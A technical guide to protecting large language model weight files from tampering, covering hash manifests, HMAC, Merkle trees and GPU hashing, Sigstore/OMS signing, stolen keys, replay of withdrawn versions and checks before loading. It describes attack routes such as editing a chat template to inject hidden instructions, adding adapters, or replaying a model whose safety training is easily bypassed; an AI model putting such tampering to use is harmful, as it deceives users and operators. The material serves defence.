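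Researchers test the strength of SHA-256 by attacking versions with fewer than the full 64 steps. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* reported a colliding pair that took 1.2 hours to find on 64 processor threads. In *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended practical attacks to 35 steps. In a follow-up, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduced the complexity of attacking 36 steps to 2^58.1, which is within reach of a large computing effort, and attacked 38 steps with a complexity of 2^104.3. The 39 steps in the title apply only to the related function SHA-512. Preimage attacks cover more steps but remain theoretical. In *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the record from 45 steps to 47.

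None of these attacks comes near the full 64 steps, and SHA-256 remains a sound choice. But one paper raised the practical record by four steps, so it is sensible to store the hash function's name with each digest to make a later switch easier.

### A manifest for the whole folder

A manifest lists every file in a model with its digest. These commands make one for version 3 of the running example:

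```sh
cd model-70b-v3
find . -type f -print0 | xargs -0 -r -n 1 -P 8 sha256sum \
  | LC_ALL=C sort -k 2 > ../model-70b-v3.sha256
sha256sum ../model-70b-v3.sha256
```

The long command finds every file, hashes eight at a time and sorts the results by path. The last command hashes the manifest itself, which gives one 64-character digest for the whole model. Without sorting, two machines could list the same folder in different orders and produce different digests. `LC_ALL=C` makes both machines sort by byte value instead of by local language rules.

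Each line of the manifest needs a path as well as a digest. If an attacker swapped the contents of two weight files, the set of digests would stay the same, so a check without paths would miss the swap. Paths should be relative to the model's folder, so that the manifest also works on machines that store the model elsewhere. Each file needs its own digest because a single digest of all 30 files joined together would stay the same if someone moved bytes from the end of one file to the start of the next.

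The manifest has to cover every file that affects how the model loads or what it answers.

| File | What an attacker could do by editing it |
|---|---|
| The 30 weight files | Change the model's calculations |
| Index | Make the loader take a tensor from a different file |
| Model configuration | Change the structure or constants that the loader uses |
| Generation settings | Make answers more random or cut them short |
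| Tokenizer files | Turn the user's words into the wrong numeric codes |
| Chat template, which arranges a conversation into the model's input | Add a hidden instruction to every conversation |
| Python files, if the model has any | Run code on the machine that loads the model |

To check the folder later, a program repeats the procedure and compares the two lists:

```sh
find . -type f -print0 | xargs -0 -r -n 1 -P 8 sha256sum \
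  | LC_ALL=C sort -k 2 | diff ../model-70b-v3.sha256 -
```

No output means the lists match. The more common command, `sha256sum --check`, tests only the files named in the manifest, so it misses any that an attacker has added. An added file can matter because some loaders automatically apply an adapter (a small set of extra weights) if they find one in the folder.

`find -type f` skips symbolic links, which are pointers to files stored elsewhere. Hugging Face's download cache normally presents a model as a folder of these links, so the command above would produce an empty manifest there. Without the `-r` option, it would produce a more confusing manifest with one line, whose digest begins e3b0c442, the SHA-256 of empty input. Two such manifests always match, even if the model has changed. `find -L` follows the links and hashes the real files. For a released model, it is safer to copy the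 files into an ordinary folder and reject any links, since a link can lead outside the folder. In either case, the owner should count the lines in the manifest before trusting it.

Some files don't belong in the manifest, such as version-control records, temporary files and a signature added after hashing. The owner should exclude them by exact path, because a broad rule such as "ignore hidden files" would let an attacker add a hidden file that the check would miss. The exclusion list must also come from the person doing the check, because an attacker could edit a list that came with the model.

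### Where to keep the reference digest

A checksum manifest in the same folder as the weights detects file corruption from damaged disks and interrupted downloads, but it doesn't protect against deliberate tampering, because anyone who can replace a weight file can usually replace the manifest too.

The reference digest should be stored where someone with write access to the weights cannot change it. The deployment settings are a good choice if a second person has to approve changes to them. The serving job then receives the version number and the manifest's digest together. Write-once storage in a separate cloud account also works, as long as different people administer it. The digest is only 64 characters long, so it is easy to keep in both.

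People who download a model can compare its digests with ones the developer has published somewhere other than the download site. If there are none, they can record their own at the first download, but these will reveal only later changes.

Keeping the digest elsewhere doesn't help if the attacker controls the machine that checks the file against it, because the attacker can make that machine report a match.

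### HMAC and its limits

Sometimes the manifest has to travel with the files. HMAC lets the owner protect it with a secret key: the maker computes a tag from the key and the manifest, and the checker, who has the same key, computes the tag again and compares. With K for the key, M for the manifest and H for SHA-256, the tag is

HMAC(K, M) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ M))

Here ‖ joins two strings, ⊕ combines them bit by bit (giving 1 where the bits differ), and ipad and opad are fixed 64-byte patterns. The key in the formula is already padded with zeros to 64 bytes.

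The outer hash in HMAC prevents an attack that works against the simpler H(K ‖ M). A SHA-256 digest is the complete state of the calculation after the last block, so someone who knows H(K ‖ M) and the length of the input can continue from that state and compute a valid tag for a manifest with extra data at the end, without knowing the key.

In Python, computing the tag takes a few lines:

```python
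import hmac

key = open("/run/secrets/manifest.key", "rb").read()
manifest = open("model-70b-v3.sha256", "rb").read()
print(hmac.digest(key, manifest, "sha256").hex())
```

The owner runs this program to make the tag, and each serving machine runs it with the same key to check the tag, so every machine that can check a tag can also forge one. An intruder who takes the key from one of the ten serving machines can alter a weight file, rebuild the manifest and run the program to produce a valid tag. If the intruder can also write to the registry, the other nine machines will accept the altered model.

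A key management service can reduce this risk by keeping the key inside the service. AWS has separate permissions for generating and verifying a tag, so the owner can allow the release job to generate tags and the serving jobs only to verify them. A digital signature lets people outside the organization, who have no access to its key service, verify a file without being able to sign one.

In *Modelstamp*, Dhekne (2026) tested what checksums and HMAC can detect. Modelstamp is a Python library that saves a model alongside a manifest containing the file's name, size and SHA-256 digest, as well as details of the model and the software installed at the time. An HMAC tag is optional. Before opening the model, the library checks the tag if there is one, then the size, then the digest. Dhekne tried eight ways of tampering with the files. The last column of the table below adds a remedy for each one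 that succeeded.

| Tampering | Result | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model but not the manifest | Rejected: digest doesn't match | |
| Replace the model and an untagged manifest | Accepted | An HMAC tag, or a reference digest kept elsewhere |
| Edit the digest in an untagged manifest | Rejected: digest doesn't match | |
| Edit the description of the model in an untagged manifest | Accepted | An HMAC tag |
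| Replace a tagged pair with an untagged pair | Rejected: tag missing | |
| Replace the pair and tag it with an untrusted key | Rejected: tag invalid | |
| Replace the pair and tag it with the shared key | Accepted | A digital signature |
| Put back an older pair with its genuine tag | Accepted | A separate record of the current version |

All eight results matched Dhekne's predictions. Because Dhekne wrote both the library and the tests, the results show what the design can do, but not how often it would stop real attacks. The library rejected the untagged pair only because the check required a tag. A program that checks a tag only when one is present would have accepted the pair.

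The last row describes a replay. Suppose the owner withdraws version 2 because users can easily get around its safety training. An attacker with write access puts the old files back under the current name, together with the old manifest and tag. Every digest is correct and the tag is genuine, so neither SHA-256 nor HMAC can reveal the switch. The serving job has to get the expected version number, 3, from a separate source.

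A model's behavior can also change when its files have not, because someone has updated the software that runs it. Modelstamp compares the installed versions of relevant packages with those in the manifest. In 14 test cases, it reported the ten relevant changes and reported nothing in the other four, which involved unrelated packages or no change at all. It tracks nine packages, mostly for models that use tabular data. PyTorch is not among them, so the owner of a large language model would have to record the versions of untracked packages separately.

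### How long it takes to hash 140 GB

In Dhekne's test, hashing took 0.032 seconds for a 10 MiB file, 0.326 seconds for 100 MiB and 3.334 seconds for 1 GiB, which is 307 to 312 MiB per second. (One MiB is 1,048,576 bytes.) At that rate, hashing the 140 GB of the running example, about 133,500 MiB, one file after another would take just over seven minutes. This is an extrapolation, since 140 GB is about 130 times the size of the largest test file. The test files were already cached in memory, so reading from a slow disk would add time.

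Other computers may be several times faster, because many recent processors have built-in instructions for SHA-256. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that a processor would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each, one after another. That is 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, so 140 GB would take 50 to 100 seconds.

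Hashing eight files at once, as in the commands above, would also cut the time for the 30 files to about a minute, even at Dhekne's speed, as long as the storage can deliver 2.6 GB per second.

### Merkle trees and graphics processors

Hashing several files in parallel is easy, but a single file is harder to speed up because SHA-256 needs the result of each block before it can process the next. A Merkle tree avoids this. The program cuts the data into chunks and hashes each one separately, in any order or all at once. It then joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one digest, the root, remains. The manifest above is a simple version of this, with one digest per file and a single digest over the list.

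With blocks of 8,192 bytes, the 140 GB model has about 17.1 million block digests, and 25 rounds of pairing reduce them to a root. If the owner changes one block, the program only has to rehash that block and recompute the 25 digests above it.

A Merkle root differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same data, and it depends on the block size and on how the program handles an odd number of digests. Whoever creates the root and whoever checks it must therefore follow the same rules. Those rules should also distinguish data blocks from pairs of digests, for example by putting one byte in front of every block and a different byte in front of every pair before hashing. Otherwise an attacker could pass off a list of digests as the original data.

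Merkle trees suit graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, because a GPU can hash thousands of blocks at once. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) describe their system for hashing a model after it has reached GPU memory. They argue for checking a model before every use, and mention an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged the company's models.

Each GPU thread in Sentry hashes one 8,192-byte block, and a second program combines the digests. A model's layers usually sit in separate parts of GPU memory, and Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of handling this. The memory figures are for GPT2-XL, an 8.6 GB language model and the largest they tested.

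| Method | How it works | Extra memory | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalesced | Copies all layers into one continuous area, then hashes it | 8.6 GB | Slightly slower than in-place |
| Per-layer | Builds a tree for each layer, then combines the roots | 54 MB | Usually slowest, especially with many layers |
| In-place | Uses a table of addresses to hash the layers where they are | 54 MB | Usually fastest |

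For the running example, the coalesced method would need another 140 GB of GPU memory. The in-place method would need a little under 1 GB if the requirement grows in proportion. The per-layer method can still be worth the extra time because it shows which layers have changed, which helps when checking a fine-tuning job that was supposed to leave most layers unchanged.

On an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, Sentry computed SHA-256 trees 1.1 to 30 times as fast as the standard method on a CPU. On an A100, a data center GPU, the best result was 52.4 times as fast. The paper's headline figure of 269 times is for SHA-3, a newer hash function that runs slowly on ordinary CPUs because they lack special instructions for it like those they have for SHA-256. In all these comparisons, the CPU program hashed the model as one long stream, although the CPU had 64 cores. Spreading a Merkle tree over those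 cores would have narrowed the gap.

Sentry can also use lattice hashing, which adds up the block digests instead of pairing them. Each digest consists of many 16-bit numbers, and the program adds the matching numbers, dropping any overflow. To replace a block, it subtracts the old digest and adds the new one. Each block's hash must include the block's index, or an attacker could rearrange the blocks unnoticed, because a sum is the same in any order. For models, Sentry ran this method 5 to 500 times as fast as a processor did.

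Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs designed a similar system for Intel GPUs. It handles models that don't fit in GPU memory by loading one chunk at a time, hashing it, freeing the memory and building the tree from the stored digests. When a new version shares layers with an old one, the system can reuse their digests. They write that it cuts the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but they report no measurements, so Sentry's results are the better evidence.

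For the running example, a GPU would often save little time, because an ordinary processor hashing eight files at once can keep up with a 10-gigabit-per-second download. GPU hashing makes more sense when the weights come from very fast local storage, or when the owner wants to check them again while they are in GPU memory. NVIDIA's cuPQC library includes SHA-2, SHA-3 and Merkle trees, so teams that need GPU hashing can start from existing code.

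### Common mistakes

A storage service's own checksum may differ from a file's SHA-256 digest, and the two are easy to confuse. Amazon S3, the AWS object storage service, gives every stored file a label called an ETag. For a small, simple upload, this is often the file's digest under MD5, an older hash function. For a large file uploaded in parts, S3 hashes the MD5 digests of the parts together and adds a hyphen and the number of parts. A 4.58 GB weight file sent in 8 MiB parts would have an ETag ending in roughly "-546". With some types of encryption, the ETag isn't an MD5 digest.

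S3 can also compute SHA-256 checksums, but for an upload in parts it reports

SHA-256(SHA-256(part 1) ‖ SHA-256(part 2) ‖ …)

which differs from the SHA-256 digest of the whole file and changes with the part size. An engineer who compares the two will think that an intact file is corrupt, and may then turn the check off. These checksums are useful for confirming that an upload arrived intact. For later checks, the owner should compute the manifest before uploading and store it separately.

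If the owner encrypts the files before upload, as in the running example, the storage service's checksums cover the encrypted bytes. A second manifest of the encrypted files is useful because it lets a backup program check its copies without permission to decrypt them.

MD5 is no longer safe for this purpose. An ordinary computer can produce two files with the same MD5 digest in seconds, so a dishonest supplier could carry out the two-version trick described above. Finding a file whose digest matches that of someone else's file is still impractical, although Guo and colleagues also improved the theoretical preimage attacks on MD5. SHA-256 is available everywhere, so there is no reason to rely on MD5's remaining strength.

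People who compare digests by eye often check only the first few characters. Eight characters represent 32 bits, so an attacker needs about 4.3 billion attempts to match them. An ordinary computer can finish this search in minutes, because an attacker who varies only the last few bytes of the 4.58 GB file can reuse the hash state from all the earlier blocks. A program should always compare all 64 characters.

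Hashing a file while another program is still writing it gives the digest of an incomplete file. This can easily happen with a 912 GB checkpoint on a shared disk. The training job should write each file under a temporary name, close it and then give it its final name, and the hashing program should ignore temporary names. Modelstamp prepares the model and its manifest in this way before replacing the old pair. Modelstamp also tries to restore the old model if the replacement fails halfway, because a file system generally can't replace two files in one step.

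Some programs compute a digest but never compare it with anything. The sample loader in Spoczynski and Melara's paper marks a model as verified as soon as it has computed the digest, then checks signatures only if the user supplies keys. The owner can test for this problem by adding a space to the end of the configuration file in a test copy of the model. The space changes the file's digest but doesn't affect how the model loads, so if the program loads the copy, the check isn't working.

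## Signing a model so that others can verify its source

A digital signature avoids the weakness of HMAC because the maker signs the manifest with a private key, and the machines that check it hold only the public key. An intruder who takes over a serving machine therefore finds no key there that can sign an altered model.

A signature also takes less work than a plain digest. Each new version has a new digest, which has to reach the verifier by a route that an attacker can't tamper with. The public key has to be delivered that way only once, and the verifier can then use it to check every later release. But if an attacker replaces the public key with their own, the attacker's signatures will pass the check.

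### How a signature works

ECDSA, a common signature method, uses points on an elliptic curve. Everyone shares a starting point G, and repeatedly adding G to itself produces n different points before they repeat, where n is about 2^256. The signer picks a secret number d as the private key and publishes the point Q = dG, which is G added to itself d times. Computing Q from d is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover d from Q on an ordinary computer.

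To sign a digest z, the signer picks a new random number k and computes two numbers, with all arithmetic modulo n:

r = x-coordinate of kG

s = (z + r·d) / k

The signature is the pair (r, s). The verifier computes the digest z again from the data and checks that r is the x-coordinate of the point

(z/s)·G + (r/s)·Q

Since Q = dG, this point equals ((z + r·d)/s)·G, which is kG. If someone has changed the data, z is different and the check fails. Computing a new s that matches the new z requires d.

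The number k must stay secret and must never repeat. Anyone with two signatures that share a k can calculate k = (z₁ − z₂)/(s₁ − s₂), and from that the private key. Sony reused k in its PlayStation 3 signatures, which is a good reason to use an established library. The method signs only a short digest, so for a 140 GB model, hashing the files takes nearly all the time.

### The layers of an OMS signature

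OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, for signing a whole model at once. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that covers the weights, configuration and tokenizer and leaves the model's files unchanged.

Signing each file separately would let users mix signed files that don't belong together, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). An attacker could put version 2's tokenizer beside version 3's weights, and every signature would still be valid.

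An OMS signature has four layers. The innermost is the manifest, and the second is an in-toto statement, a standard way to write a claim about software. For the running example it looks roughly like this, without two fields that hold type labels:

```json
{
  "subject": [
    {"name": "model-70b-v3", "digest": {"sha256": "…"}}
  ],
  "predicate": {
    "serialization": {
      "method": "files",
      "hash_type": "sha256",
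      "allow_symlinks": false,
      "ignore_paths": [".git", "…"]
    },
    "resources": [
      {"name": "config.json", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "…"},
      {"name": "model-00001-of-00030.safetensors",
       "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "…"}
    ]
  }
}
```

The "subject" holds one root digest for the whole model, and "resources" is the manifest. The root digest won't match the `sha256sum` digest of the text manifest, because the two programs hash differently formatted lists. The project's README still describes the individual files as the subject, so anyone writing a program to read these signatures should look at a real signature first.

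The third layer is a DSSE envelope (Dead Simple Signing Envelope), which holds the statement, its type and the signature. The signature covers this string:

"DSSEv1" + length of type + type + length of statement + statement

with a space between the parts. Including the type stops an attacker from passing off a signed document of one kind as another, and the lengths fix where each part ends.

The outermost layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds what the verifier needs to check the signature. Sigstore is an open-source project for signing software. Depending on the signing method, the bundle can hold information about a public key, a chain of certificates, or a certificate with a record from a public log. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) chose to keep the signature in a separate file because storing it inside the model would mean adapting a growing number of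 model formats.

### Signing and verifying the example model

The commands below use version 1.1.1 of the model-signing library, as described in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). The release signer makes a key pair once and then signs each release:

```sh
pip install model-signing==1.1.1

# Once
openssl ecparam -name prime256v1 -genkey -noout -out release.priv
openssl ec -in release.priv -pubout -out release.pub

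# For each release
model_signing sign key model-70b-v3 \
  --private_key release.priv --signature model-70b-v3.sig
```

Someone who has the model, the signature file and the public key can then run:

```sh
model_signing verify key model-70b-v3 \
  --public_key release.pub --signature model-70b-v3.sig
```

The library first checks the signature, then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the signed list. Red Hat tested this by deleting the configuration file from a signed copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model, and verification failed. To read the signed statement itself, a user can decode it:

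```sh
jq -r .dsseEnvelope.payload model-70b-v3.sig | base64 -d | jq .
```

The `--ignore_unsigned_files` option makes the library accept files that aren't in the manifest, so an attacker can add an adapter to the folder without causing verification to fail. The signer can also exclude paths from the signature. Since version 1.1.0, the library records those paths and can skip them automatically when verifying. An outsider can't change the signed list of exclusions but can put anything at a listed path, so the verifier should read the list before relying on it.

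The verification program can fail too. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the command-line tool in version 1.0 could report success and return the exit code for success even when verification had failed. A deployment script that relied on that code would have loaded an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* recommends checking the downloaded library against a known SHA-256 digest before use, since an attacker who replaces the library can make every model pass.

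### Establishing whose key it is

The key pair above has no name attached, so the verifier must rely on whoever delivered `release.pub` to know whose key it is. That is enough for a private laboratory with ten serving machines, where an engineer can install the key along with the rest of the system.

A certificate is a short document, signed by a certificate authority, stating that a public key belongs to a particular person, team or company until a given date. The authority may have a certificate from another authority, and the chain ends at a root certificate that the verifier already trusts. A company can install one root certificate on all its machines and then give each team its own signing certificate, without sending new public keys to those machines.

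The verification command that Maruseac and colleagues give for certificates takes a root certificate but no expected name. If the company's root also covers certificates for other teams, a signature from one of those teams may pass verification. A root used only for model releases avoids this. Otherwise, the verifier has to check separately that the name in the certificate is the expected one.

Keyless signing replaces the long-lived key with a login. There is still a key, but it exists only briefly. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* and its *Security model* describe a process that works as follows:

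1. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. An automated job can use its own identity instead of a person's.
2. The signing program makes a new key pair and sends the public key, with proof of the login, to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio.
3. Fulcio issues a certificate containing the public key, the login identity and the name of the provider. On the public service it lasts about ten minutes.
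4. The program signs the statement and then discards the private key.
5. Rekor, a public log that accepts additions but no changes, records the certificate and the signature. It returns a proof of the entry, which goes into the bundle.

Ten minutes is enough even for a very large model, because the library hashes the files before it starts signing. The commands are:

```sh
model_signing sign sigstore model-70b-v3 \
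  --signature model-70b-v3.sig

model_signing verify sigstore model-70b-v3 \
  --signature model-70b-v3.sig \
  --identity "$SIGNER" --identity_provider "$PROVIDER"
```

Here `$SIGNER` is the exact login identity that the verifier expects, and `$PROVIDER` is the web address of the login service.

| | Bare key pair | Certificate chain | Keyless signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier needs first | The public key | The root certificate and the expected name | The expected identity and provider, and Sigstore's root |
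| What the signer must protect | The private key, for as long as anyone accepts it | The private key, until the certificate expires | The login account or automated job |
| What the public learns | Nothing | Nothing, unless the model is public | Who signed and when |
| Best use | Private laboratory | Company registry | Public release |

Sigstore recommends keyless signing as the default for every machine learning pipeline. This is good advice for a public release, because strangers can check the model without first getting a key from the developer, and the developer has no long-term signing key to guard. For secret work, the public log is a problem because it permanently shows the signer's identity and the time of signing, though it doesn't contain the weights. The identity of an automated job on GitHub includes the names of the organization, repository, workflow and branch, so a laboratory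 could reveal the code name of an unannounced model by signing it.

A company that wants keyless signing without a public record can run its own Sigstore service. The library accepts the service's addresses and public keys through the `--trust_config` option. securesign's *Model Transparency*, a modified version of the library, adds a simpler setup and can sign models in a container registry. Some of its options use hyphens where version 1.1.1 uses underscores, so commands don't always work in both.

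### Why the verifier must name the signer

Anyone with a Google account can get a genuine Sigstore certificate. An attacker can therefore download version 3, alter one weight file and sign the result under their own name. The signature will be mathematically correct, the certificate will be real and the log will contain the entry, but the signer's name will not be the publisher's.

For this reason, CoSAI wants verifiers to compare the signer's identity with their organization's policy before they check the files. Sigstore's *model_signing* library enforces part of this by requiring the user to supply a key, a root certificate, or an identity and provider for verification. According to its documentation, signing works with default settings but verification doesn't, because no default signer would make sense.

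This check is useless if a script reads the expected identity from the signature file and passes it to the verification command, because the command then accepts every signer. Copying the identity from a description next to the model is no better, since whoever replaced the model can also edit the description. The expected identity belongs in the verifier's own settings, with the same protection as a reference digest.

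Verification checks the login provider as well as the signer's identity. A signature made through a GitHub login fails if the verifier expects the same email address from Google. This check is useful because another login service might let someone register an address without proving that it is theirs.

### Stolen keys and old signatures

Someone who steals a bare signing key can sign altered models that will pass verification by anyone who still accepts the key. Suppose a thief copies the release key on March 10 and the owner notices on March 24. The owner wants verifiers to trust signatures from before March 10 and reject later ones, but an ordinary signature doesn't prove when someone made it, so the thief can backdate a signature by setting a computer's clock back to February.

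A trusted timestamp solves this problem. A separate service signs the time together with a digest of the signature, so a thief can't backdate a signature without also having that service's key. For signatures made without Sigstore, Red Hat's description of the bundle lists only the public key or certificate chain and no timestamp, so owners who sign this way need another record of the date. One option is to copy each signature file into write-once storage on the day of release. Without a record of the date, an owner whose key is stolen has to make a new key, sign every genuine release again and replace the public key on every verifier.

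If a signing key is stolen, the certificate authority can revoke its certificate before the expiry date by adding it to a public list. This helps only if the verifier checks the list, and a machine without network access may have an old copy. The owner should try a revoked certificate on a test machine to see whether the software rejects it.

Timestamps also let a verifier accept a keyless signature after its ten-minute certificate has expired. Under Sigstore's *Spec* for client software, the verifier checks that the signing time, not the present date, falls within the certificate's validity period. The verifier can do this years later, even offline, because the bundle contains the evidence.

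Keyless signing leaves little for a key thief to steal, but an attacker who takes over the login account can sign in its name. If an automated job does the signing, anyone who can edit that job can do the same. The public log doesn't prevent this, and it alerts the company only if someone watches the log for signatures under the company's identity. Sigstore is developing a monitor to do this. Its claim that the log keeps a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them is therefore too strong. The company can't remove a bad entry, so it has to tell verifiers which digests or dates to reject.

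None of these methods stops an attacker from replaying a withdrawn version, because its signature is still genuine. Revoking the key would also invalidate the good releases signed with it. The simplest remedy is to add a file containing the version number to the model's folder before signing. The serving job can then compare the signed number with the one in its deployment settings. People outside the organization need a signed, short-lived notice of the current version. Without an expiry date, an attacker could replay an old notice too.

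### Keeping the signing key away from the files

A signature protects against people who can write the files only if they can't also sign them, which is why the role table separates the training job from the release signer. The private key should preferably be on a separate device. The library supports hardware that uses the PKCS #11 standard, which can sign without revealing the key. An intruder on the release machine may still be able to request signatures while the device is connected, but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. Requiring a second person to approve each signature adds little work, since a model has few releases.

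A developer whose signing key is well protected can still unknowingly sign a model that has been tampered with. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted code while the company was building its software. CoSAI cites the attack as a case of leaked signing keys, but SolarWinds signed the altered software itself. A model could be altered in the same way between the end of training and its release.

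To narrow this gap, CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible and again at publication. In the running example, the training job could sign its finished output under its own identity, which serving machines would not accept. The release signer would verify that signature before adding the one that serving machines accept. This would reveal any change made between the two signings, but not one made during training. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, by the developer ralphbean, describes two ways to store several signatures with a model, as separate files or as lines of a single file.

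### The supply chain argument and adoption so far

The case for signing public models rests on a comparison with open-source software. In *Position*, a paper for the ICML machine learning conference, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue that people download models from strangers much as programmers download software packages, and face similar risks. For example, an attacker can replace a model with malware, or a developer can unknowingly train one with a vulnerable version of a software framework. Attackers have already exploited some of these risks.

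In slides for the same paper, Meiklejohn and colleagues mark eight points of attack between the source code and the user. They note that researchers have studied poisoned training data extensively, and argue that the other points deserve more attention. Signing helps most with two of the eight, the upload of a modified model and the compromise of a model hub. Five others happen before or during training, so the developer would sign the damaged model without knowing it. The eighth is the use of a compromised model, where a signature helps only if the damage came after signing. Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore call signing a first step. They also propose cryptographic proofs of whether a model's training data included a particular item.

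The tools became ready for general use in 2025. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer worked on the library within OpenSSF, which released version 1.0 on April 4 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The OMS format followed on June 25, and version 1.1.1 of the library on October 10.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. One example is a 131 GB copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, about the size of the running example. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so the signature on this copy proves that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but not that they match what Meta trained.

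NVIDIA's instructions tell users to download the certificate from the same service as the model, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. Users can avoid this problem for later downloads by saving the certificate once and confirming it through another channel.

IBM signs its Granite models with Sigstore. IBM's verification command specifies both a Granite release address and IBM's own login service, so a signature from another account fails verification. IBM still describes the feature as experimental and warns that changes may break existing setups.

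Model hubs could also sign on behalf of their users. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Google's model hub Kaggle in which the hub signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. The uploader has to do almost nothing, and the signature exposes accounts that pretend to be Meta. However, the hub also acts as the login provider, so an attacker who controls it might be able to sign as any user. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk from a compromised distributor holds only if the developer signs before uploading, with an identity that the hub doesn't control, and users check that identity.

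Signing still appears to be uncommon on public hubs. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that open hubs rarely have signatures covering a whole release, because people treat templates and configuration files as code they can keep editing. The paper's attack works through these unsigned files, and signing and checking the whole folder would prevent it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds real adoption among publishers, but says enforcement is still manual when servers download models. Hugging Face hosted more than 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to a commentary from RUSI, a British defense think tank, but there seems to be no published count of how many are signed.

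Many people also run compressed copies that the developer never signed. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for such copies. Of the 198 that contained a weight file, none recorded the full software environment that produced it, although 19 named the release of the compression program. Without that information, a user can't simply repeat the compression and compare digests.

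A person who compresses a model can sign the result, but the signature proves only who made it, and it would be just as valid if that person had added a backdoor during compression. Liu and Tsai showed that others can make a stronger check by repeating the compression and comparing the files. After supplying two kinds of missing settings, they exactly reproduced seven of eight compressed files from four repositories on ordinary x86 processors. They propose that whoever compresses a model sign a list of all the inputs and settings, so that others can repeat the work. In the running example, the developer can spare users this trouble by making and signing the 38.3 GB and 26.4 GB versions itself.

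## Checking files before they are loaded, and what a passed check leaves unproved

Version 3 of the example model passes through several systems between the release signer and a running server, and the owner can check its signature or digests at any of them. A late check covers more of the route, because it also catches changes made at earlier stages, but an early one stops a bad file before ten machines have downloaded it.

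| Where the check sits | What it can catch | What can still change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to the registry | Damaged uploads and files from an unapproved source | The stored files |
| Promotion to production | A version that nobody has approved or tested | The stored files |
| Admission of a deployment | A deployment that names an unapproved version | The bytes behind the name, unless the name includes a digest that the machine enforces |
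| Download to the serving machine | Changes in storage or on the network | The copy on the machine's disk |
| Loading | Changes on that disk | The weights in memory |

Only the last two checks cover the bytes that reach the serving machine, so at least one of them should be mandatory. The earlier checks save time and enforce approvals. Promotion, for example, is a good point to ask for test results as well as a signature, since someone usually has to make a decision then anyway.

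### Checking before parsing, and refusing on failure

A file has to be checked before it is deserialized, which is when a program turns the stored bytes into objects it can work with. Loading a pickle file can run code, and that code could switch off a later check or copy the machine's credentials before the check reported a mismatch. Safetensors removes this danger, but the server still has to parse the header, the configuration and the tokenizer, and an attacker could exploit a bug in any of those parsers. A hashing program avoids the problem because it reads each file as bytes without parsing the contents.

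A malware scan can't replace a digest check, which accepts only the files that the owner approved. A scanner accepts any file in which it finds no known signs of malice. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs, quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, warn against treating repository-level scanning as a guarantee of safety.

A start-up script for a serving machine can be short. Here `start-server` stands for whichever program runs the model:

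```sh
#!/bin/sh
set -eu
model_signing verify key /models/model-70b-v3 \
  --public_key /etc/model-keys/release.pub \
  --signature /models/model-70b-v3.sig
exec start-server /models/model-70b-v3
```

The `set -e` option ends the script if verification returns an error, so the server never starts. An engineer who adds `|| true` to get past one failure makes the script ignore every later failure too. Adding `| tee verify.log` to keep a record has the same effect, though less obviously, because the shell then takes its exit code from `tee`, which succeeds even when verification fails. In Bash, `set -o pipefail` fixes the `tee` problem.

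The script should also stop if the check can't finish, for example because the signature file is missing, the key server is unreachable or the verifier has crashed. These failures can be accidental, but an attacker who controls the storage can also delete the signature. If the server starts anyway, the attacker doesn't need to forge one.

If servers refuse to load files that fail a check, anyone who can damage the stored files can keep new servers from starting. Servers already running continue to work, and the owner can restore the files from write-once storage. For most owners an outage is better than serving an altered model, but it is easier to make that choice before the first failure than during it.

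### Which deliveries an admission check can cover

Many companies run their models on Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts and manages programs across a group of machines. To run a program, a user submits a description of a pod, a set of containers (packaged programs) that run together and can share storage. Before anything starts, admission controllers can accept, change or reject the description. They are convenient for enforcing a rule such as "only signed models", but they act before the model is downloaded.

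Whether an admission controller's check applies to the files that are later loaded depends on how the model is delivered. A container image has a digest, so a pod specification can name the exact image, and the software that fetches it will reject anything else. When the controller approves that digest, it also approves the exact bytes that will be loaded. If the model is in object storage, the specification contains only an address. The controller could look up the files at that address, but someone could replace them before they are downloaded.

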